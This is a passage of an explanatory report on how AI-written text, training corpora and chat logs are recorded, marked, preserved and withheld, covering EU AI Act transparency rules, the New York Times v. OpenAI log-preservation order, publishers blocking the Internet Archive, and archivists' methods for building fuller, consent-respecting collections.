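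In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo (2026) distinguishes a log of the documents used in training from a citation for a model's answer. Developers can already keep the log, but tracing an answer back through a model's parameters to particular documents gives only "probabilistic approximations". For archivists, the chain of custody breaks at this step. A system that instead searches a collection when somebody asks a question can cite each item, and the archive can withdraw the item later.

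Lo, the University of Virginia's librarian, concludes that archives that cannot secure proper provenance should refuse requests to train on sensitive, donor-restricted or community-linked collections. The argument is strongest for such material. Applying it to the public web would remove even more first-hand testimony from training data while leaving the AI summaries in.

### What the EU requires of AI-written text

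Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect its origin. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes an amending law that gave older systems until 2 December 2026. Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

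An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as a bridge closure, has a separate duty to disclose that AI generated or altered it. But Garina (2026) explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control. If the town were in the EU and the clerk's quick skim counted as review, the page would need no visible label. The vendor's hidden mark would then be the only sign of AI, and few residents would know how to look for it.

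A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. Because no single technique meets the Act's standards, the code encourages providers to combine several, such as signed metadata and watermarks, and asks them to offer detection tools. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that the code had 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

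The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 give more detail about exemptions. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in every official language. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the translations by November. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

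Standard editing is exempt from marking, and the draft guidelines counted grammar correction as standard editing. This sensibly avoids marking every spellchecked email. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that such a correction can change a writer's conclusion, and that change could then go unmarked.

Whether summaries need marking is open to argument. According to the law firm Covington, the May draft treated both summaries and translations as substantive changes that need marking. The final guidelines are more lenient about translations. A vendor would have a hard time arguing that a summary, like a translation, only restates its source when the summary is one-fortieth as long as the transcript.

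The European Commission lists another exemption that matters more for training corpora. It covers outputs that pass only from machine to machine, are processed automatically and are never shown to humans. When a developer has a model rewrite web pages solely to train another model, the rewritten pages seem to fit this description. If so, the law does not require a mark on the version the next model learns from, though it requires one on the text that a resident reads on the town's website.

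### What developers must disclose about a corpus

Article 53 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027. In the template, providers name the large public datasets and crawlers they used and give the period of collection. They also list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content collected, with a shorter list for smaller companies.

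This can show that a provider used Common Crawl, but not whose accounts of 2026 it collected. The top 10 per cent by volume is unlikely to include the website of a town of nine thousand people, the rabbit breeder's site, or most of the other small sites where AI writing has grown fastest. The template's section on synthetic data covers data the provider generated, or had others generate, for training, but not AI-written pages that a crawler happened to collect. A provider could therefore report very little synthetic data even if a quarter of the web pages it collected contained AI text.

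California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they used synthetic data and whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose. The question about cleaning is the closest either law comes to requiring developers to disclose what they left out. However, a developer could probably answer it by saying that it removed low-quality text, and a speaker of African American Language could not learn from that answer how much of the dialect was removed too.

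A provider could publish the share of pages that each filter removed, broken down by language and type of site, without revealing any individual document. This would respect both the need for short public summaries and companies' legitimate secrets. Olmo 3's developers have already published the losses at each step, but not the breakdown.

### AI involvement, accuracy and omission

A surviving mark is good evidence that AI was involved in a text, but so many steps can remove a mark that its absence is only weak evidence that AI was not involved. If 24 per cent of pages contain AI text and half of those still carry a detectable mark, a developer who treated every unmarked page as human would be wrong about roughly 14 per cent of them.

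AI involvement also has little to do with accuracy. The footbridge summary is entirely AI-written and contains no false statement, while a clerk working by hand could have misrecorded the vote as four to three. To check accuracy, someone has to compare the text with the recording, the official vote or another witness. A signature helps only by establishing which version to compare.

Neither a mark nor an accuracy check shows what the summary left out. The summary's signature would be equally valid if the assistant had mentioned all fourteen speakers or none. To find an omission, a reader needs the source, or at least a description of it.

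The World Wide Web Consortium published the W3C PROV standard in 2013. It provides a vocabulary for describing a record's provenance. The standard divides a record's history into entities (such as a recording or a summary), activities (such as transcription) and agents (people, organisations or software), and defines terms for the relationships between them.

| Term in PROV | Use in the footbridge case |
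|---|---|
| wasDerivedFrom | The summary came from the transcript, which came from the audio |
| used | The summarising step used the transcript |
| wasGeneratedBy | The summarising step produced the summary |
| wasAssociatedWith | The assistant carried out the summarising, and the clerk the posting |
| wasInvalidatedBy | The scheduled deletion destroyed the audio on day 90 |

PROV has no signatures of its own and no way to test whether a statement is true, but a vendor could sign a PROV description as it signs anything else. A town can use the last term to record that a source existed and when it was lost. Content Credentials can also list a source as an "ingredient" of a later file, so the two standards partly overlap.

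Suppose the town's page linked to such a description, with a note that the audio lasted two hours and forty minutes, the transcript had 24,000 words and fourteen residents spoke. A reader who found one sentence about residents' concerns would know that nearly everything they said was missing, but would need the transcript or the audio to learn that one of them had talked about dialysis.

A hash of the deleted audio would add little. If an exact copy turned up on a backup drive, the hash would confirm that it was genuine, but nobody can reconstruct speech from a hash. The hash also would not match a resident's phone recording of the same meeting.

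Some gaps in a record should stay, and an archivist who finds one should consider whether somebody chose to leave it. The archivist can respect that choice better with a description than with a full transcript, because a description can give the number of speakers and how long they spoke without including names or medical details.

Even a careful description covers only what the software captured, so if the microphone missed the heckler, the speaker count would miss him too.

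## Who decides what is recorded, kept and used

In the footbridge story, a vendor's default setting deleted the audio, the clerk posted the summary, and a developer who had never heard of the town wrote the quality filter. Real records also pass from one decision-maker to another, and each can choose only from what the earlier ones left. Courts are a partial exception, since they can order a company to keep records that its own rules would delete.

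### Vendors and employers

Software vendors usually make the first decision about what is kept, because most customers leave the default settings alone. With business products, vendors let the employer choose. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or the answers. If two officials in different offices ask the same model the same question, one exchange may be kept for years while OpenAI never stores the other.

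Some employers are legally required to keep records, but they can dispute the requirement. In April 2026, the US Justice Department argued that Congress had exceeded its authority in 1978 when it passed the Presidential Records Act, which gives the public ownership of presidents' official papers. The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued, fearing that the White House would abandon its limits on using personal email and encrypted messages for official business. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last* reports that in May a federal judge, who has so far found the law "likely constitutional", ordered White House staff to comply.

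Such an order can't bring back a message that has already disappeared, and a lawsuit takes months. An official can turn on disappearing messages in seconds. The same article mentions British prime minister Keir Starmer's reported use of them on WhatsApp.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" in a separate store (quoted in a later motion, News Plaintiffs, 2026).

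The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of its API, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts or customers with zero data retention. A bank with an enterprise contract could therefore still erase its conversations, but someone who had discussed private matters on a free account could not.

OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach. The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI must still keep the data it held before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI says it therefore still has some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can see and which it can use only to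 meet legal obligations. This means historians can't read this large record of what people typed, and OpenAI can't train on it.

The parties also fought over how much of the record the newspapers could examine. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that a search showed to involve the newspapers' articles. Wang refused, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The National Law Review explains that the other conversations matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They are also needed to work out how common the conversations involving the articles are.

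OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. That averages more than 1,200 per log, based on Wang's count of about 15.4 million logs. The judge called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to an extract from the order published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases.

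In July, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after they sued, and kept deleting after the May order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million, and that a processing error led to another 731,402 replacements. They also say the resulting sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false".

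Even if OpenAI is right, the sample can't include chats that users had already deleted. People probably delete their most intimate or embarrassing chats more often than others, so even a random sample of what remains would underrepresent those subjects.

The court also has to decide what AI developers may use. As of 2 November 2026, it had not ruled on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. On that view, a developer could train on a newspaper's archive without paying but might need a licence to reproduce its latest articles in answers.

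### Publishers and the Internet Archive

Publishers control who can collect their pages, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit a site. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some publishers also set their servers to refuse particular ones. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block all AI crawlers except those they have approved.

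Many publishers have extended such blocks to the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine has saved copies of web pages since 1996. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, May 2026) reported that the practice had spread from national newspapers to more than 340 local news sites in the United States. Many of these sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers, according to a passage reproduced on Techdirt's *internet archive* page, so a few companies made the decision for hundreds of towns. Reddit and 23 major news sites also block a crawler commonly used for the Wayback Machine, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

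Some of these restrictions do more lasting damage than others. The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler copy its articles but has them filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, so historians may still be able to read them later if the newspaper lifts the restriction. The New York Times blocks the crawler, so if an article changes or disappears from the newspaper's site, the Internet Archive has no copy of the original.

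The publishers mainly fear that AI companies will use the Wayback Machine to take articles they can't take from the original sites. A Times spokesperson, quoted in an article reposted on the forum Stormux, said the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. The Internet Archive calls such concerns unfounded and says it limits and monitors automated access. It quotes Deck, who found that no publisher could point to direct evidence that an AI company had taken its articles this way.

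Calling the concern "unfounded" goes too far. In 2023, The Washington Post analysed C4 and found that the Wayback Machine's web address was among the 200 largest of its about 15 million sources. This shows that archived pages can end up in a training corpus, though not that any particular newspaper lost articles. Crawlers also cost money. An article on Techdirt's *scraping* page that defends open access to the web concedes that AI bots can slow websites down or knock them offline.

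Opponents of the blocks, including Techdirt in *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), compare them to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is good for preservation but weaker for access, because nobody could copy a library's bound volumes overnight. The Internet Archive could meet much of the publishers' objection by collecting the pages now and opening them later, if the publishers let it.

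### What blocking does to the record

Web pages disappear quickly even without blocks. The Internet Archive cites a 2024 Pew study in which roughly a quarter of pages sampled from across a decade had disappeared. In its own analysis, the Archive found about 15 per cent of those missing pages in the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine's coverage was therefore patchy before anybody blocked it, but it may hold the only surviving copies of the pages it did save.

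The best-known measurement of blocking's effect on training data predates the current wave of blocking. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reported that within a year, robots.txt rules had barred AI crawlers from more than 5 per cent of the text in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28 per cent. Developers still have the 2019 copy of C4, so these figures measure what a crawler that follows robots.txt could not collect again.

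The difference between the two percentages matters more than either one. Publishers who pay reporters have the strongest reason to block crawlers, while a town that posts AI-written summaries has hardly any. If a local reporter had attended the footbridge hearing and quoted the roofer on his wife's dialysis, that article would be the best available correction to the official summary. But if the newspaper blocked Common Crawl and the town did not, a corpus built from Common Crawl would contain only the summary. Blocking may therefore raise the share of AI-written text in a corpus even if nobody publishes more of it. No one appears to have measured this effect directly.

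Developers with money can legally get round the blocks by paying for licences. O'Brien and Noveck report that a growing number of news organisations license their feeds or archives for training, following a 2023 deal between The Associated Press and OpenAI. A commercial model may learn from articles that public archives and university researchers can't collect. But such deals favour publishers big enough to negotiate. The Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation with AI companies, which a weekly newspaper in a town of nine thousand could not afford.

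### An archivist's rules for a corpus

AI developers choose among the pages that remain. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe most of the developers' collecting as "laissez-faire", since it starts from whatever is easy to download. Archives tend to start from a statement of what they want to document. The Schlesinger Library at Harvard, for example, exists to document women's lives, and its staff look for records that do so.

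Jo and Gebru describe four levels of decision at the Hoover Archives in California. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary corpus of public hearings.

| Level | What the archive decides | For a corpus of public hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Which subjects it is committed to | What residents of small towns tell their councils |
| Collection policy | What to include and where to look | Recordings and full transcripts, from towns that still have them |
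| Appraisal | Whether a source fits the mission, is rare, has a sound provenance and will matter to later generations | The footbridge audio passes, since no other source has the testimony |
| Processing | How to index each item, and what to discard as private or irrelevant | Index each speaker; leave out the wife's medical details unless she agrees |

Committees make the first two kinds of decision, and professional curators and processors make the others. Archivists also record how they appraised the material, so that later users can see what was rejected and why.

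Jo and Gebru try out the method on WebText, the corpus OpenAI built from links that Reddit users had upvoted. In a 2013 survey, Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban, so Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement for a second dataset, of English as spoken by Americans who seldom write online. Its collection policy would look for older people, women, rural residents, immigrant neighbourhoods and people with poor internet access. Staff would then approach community archives that might have recordings, or collect oral histories themselves.

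They also want people to take part in describing themselves. Community archives, which belong to the group whose records they hold, have documented minorities in English-speaking countries since the 1970s. Indigenous communities use software called Mukurtu to upload their own material, label it in their own vocabulary, flag what is sensitive and set rules for who may see or circulate it. Crowdsourcing projects in machine learning, by contrast, usually ask participants to choose from a fixed list of labels.

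Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time staff and thorough documentation are expensive, and that nobody knows how well the procedures would work at the scale of a modern corpus. Institutions could share costs through consortia, as libraries do, but library consortia have drawn complaints about bureaucracy and unequal power. Some archivists worry that quality falls as more people contribute. Selective collecting also gives power to whoever selects, though Jo and Gebru reply that having several reviewers at several levels spreads that power more widely than letting a single engineer choose. They leave open why a company that sells to internet users would pay for this work.

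The method looks more practical if a developer applies it to a small part of the corpus. Ten thousand hearings as long as the footbridge meeting would total about 240 million words. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person between five and six years, or a team of six about one year. The resulting collection would be far less than 1 per cent of the size of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, but developers already give small, carefully chosen collections extra weight at that stage.

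### Filling known gaps and saving older text

In the 1980s, American archivists developed a method for addressing such gaps. In *Who Controls the Past* (1986), Helen Samuels, then MIT's archivist, proposed the documentation strategy, a plan for recording a continuing issue, activity or place. Archivists, record creators and record users first agree on a subject. They then examine which records exist, identify what is missing and arrange for several institutions to preserve the records. If no record exists, they can create one, for instance by interviewing people.

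The planners might find the council's minutes, the engineer's report and the AI summary, and notice that nothing records how people used the footbridge. They could interview the roofer, his wife and a resident on the night shift while all three still remembered it. Interviews are a different kind of evidence from the lost audio, because people recall a dispute differently after losing the argument, but they can include someone who never attended the meeting.

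Documentation strategies require money and years of cooperation between institutions, and few archives have carried one out in full. Cook objected that people will always dispute the choice of themes, and that overlapping themes lead archivists to duplicate each other's work. He thought the method better suited to personal papers than to government records. The method is very useful here because it starts from what is missing, which no filter can do.

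Other people are trying to protect text from before chatbots became common. John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer, runs a website called Low-background Steel that lists collections of it. The site is named after steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Scientists have used this steel in sensitive radiation detectors because later steel contains traces of fallout. The list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the Arctic Code Vault, a store of software that GitHub, the code-hosting company, collected in February 2020. Common Crawl's older snapshots serve the same purpose, although they weren't made for it.

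These reserves are useful for measuring detectors' false positives and for giving later models human writing to learn from. They also keep every older bias, and they don't cover anything that happened after 2022.

### Evidence that any of this improves a model

The case for these methods rests mostly on archival experience. Jo and Gebru report no experiment in which a model trained on a deliberately collected corpus did better than one trained on scraped text. The model-collapse experiments in which researchers kept the original data support saving older text, but they did not test whether this helps a model describe people who rarely appear in the record.

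Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected some 310 hours of labelled speech from about 2,500 people in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. It used the recordings to build a Māori speech recogniser with 86 per cent accuracy, and kept control of the data. This shows that a community can produce enough material for a working system without giving it away, although speech recognition needs far less data than a large language model. The project also had no comparison group.

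The effect of respecting opt-outs is better documented. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to general knowledge, although excluding major publishers harmed performance in biomedicine. This weakens the claim that developers need everything on the web. But scores on general knowledge tests would hardly change if one town's newspaper were missing from the training data.

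Researchers could test deliberate collecting directly by adding a third model to the proposed comparison between a model trained on hearing transcripts and one trained on AI summaries. They would train the third model on an equal amount of ordinary filtered web text and have residents judge all three models' answers.

### When people choose silence

A fuller record isn't always better for the people in it, although all these proposals are based on the assumption that fuller is better. Rodney Carter, a Canadian archivist, argued in *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006) that archivists should distinguish people whom others have silenced from people who choose to be silent. A marginalised group may keep its stories out of an archive because the institution has misused them before, or because controlling them is one of the few forms of power the group has. An archivist who insists on filling the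 gap takes that power away from the group.

The same record can serve both historians and police. Boston College in Massachusetts ran an oral history project in which former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland spoke on the understanding that their interviews would stay secret until they died. US courts later made the college hand over some of the recordings for a police investigation. The interviewees had agreed to take part in historical research and could hardly have foreseen a subpoena. Chat logs carry a similar risk. In 2025, OpenAI had to keep users' deleted conversations because of a lawsuit that those users had nothing to do with.

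Refusing to collect private material protects people's privacy, but it can also leave researchers dependent on a narrow source. According to Scientific American, researchers who train AI to sort government email still often rely on messages from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Government investigators obtained those messages, and the employees who wrote them never volunteered them for research. Few other large email collections are public, partly because of privacy concerns.

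An archive could reduce the conflict by keeping a random sample of chats and deleting the rest. If a subject comes up in 1 of every 100,000 chats, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 14 per cent either way. But any single chat would probably be deleted. The National Law Review describes the 20 million logs as 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's total, whereas Wang wrote that the company held "tens of billions" of consumer logs, according to MediaPost, which would make the sample 0.2 per cent at most. The dialysis patient's question about getting home without the bridge would have a 1 in 200 chance of being kept on the first figure and 1 in 500 or less on the second. If it were kept, sampling would not have protected her privacy.

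Archives can also delay access. The US government keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, by which time most of the adults in them have died. An archive could hold chat logs or hearing transcripts on similar terms. Until they opened, it could forbid training on them and perhaps let researchers see them only in a reading room. Many archives already do this with digital collections that mix personal messages and medical bills with the files a historian wants, although this excludes anyone who can't afford to travel. Delay works only if the archive can keep the records closed, and the Belfast interviews show that a court can order an archive to hand them over, so not having the record is still the safest protection against a subpoena.

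Community control, as with Mukurtu, lets the people concerned decide. It works better for groups with institutions that can speak for them, such as a tribal council, than for the fourteen residents at a hearing, who had little in common beyond their interest in the bridge. Within a community, the people who set the rules may also exclude members who disagree with them. Control is also much harder to exercise after training, because a developer who deletes a file from the corpus can't easily remove what the finished model learned from it.

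When people withhold something, an archivist can record that they did. A note such as "one speaker asked the town not to publish her testimony" shows readers that the testimony was left out deliberately and not lost by the clerk. The note takes almost no effort to write and could be included in a training corpus with the minutes. But in a town of nine thousand people, neighbours may be able to guess who the speaker was, so the archivist should ask her about the note too.
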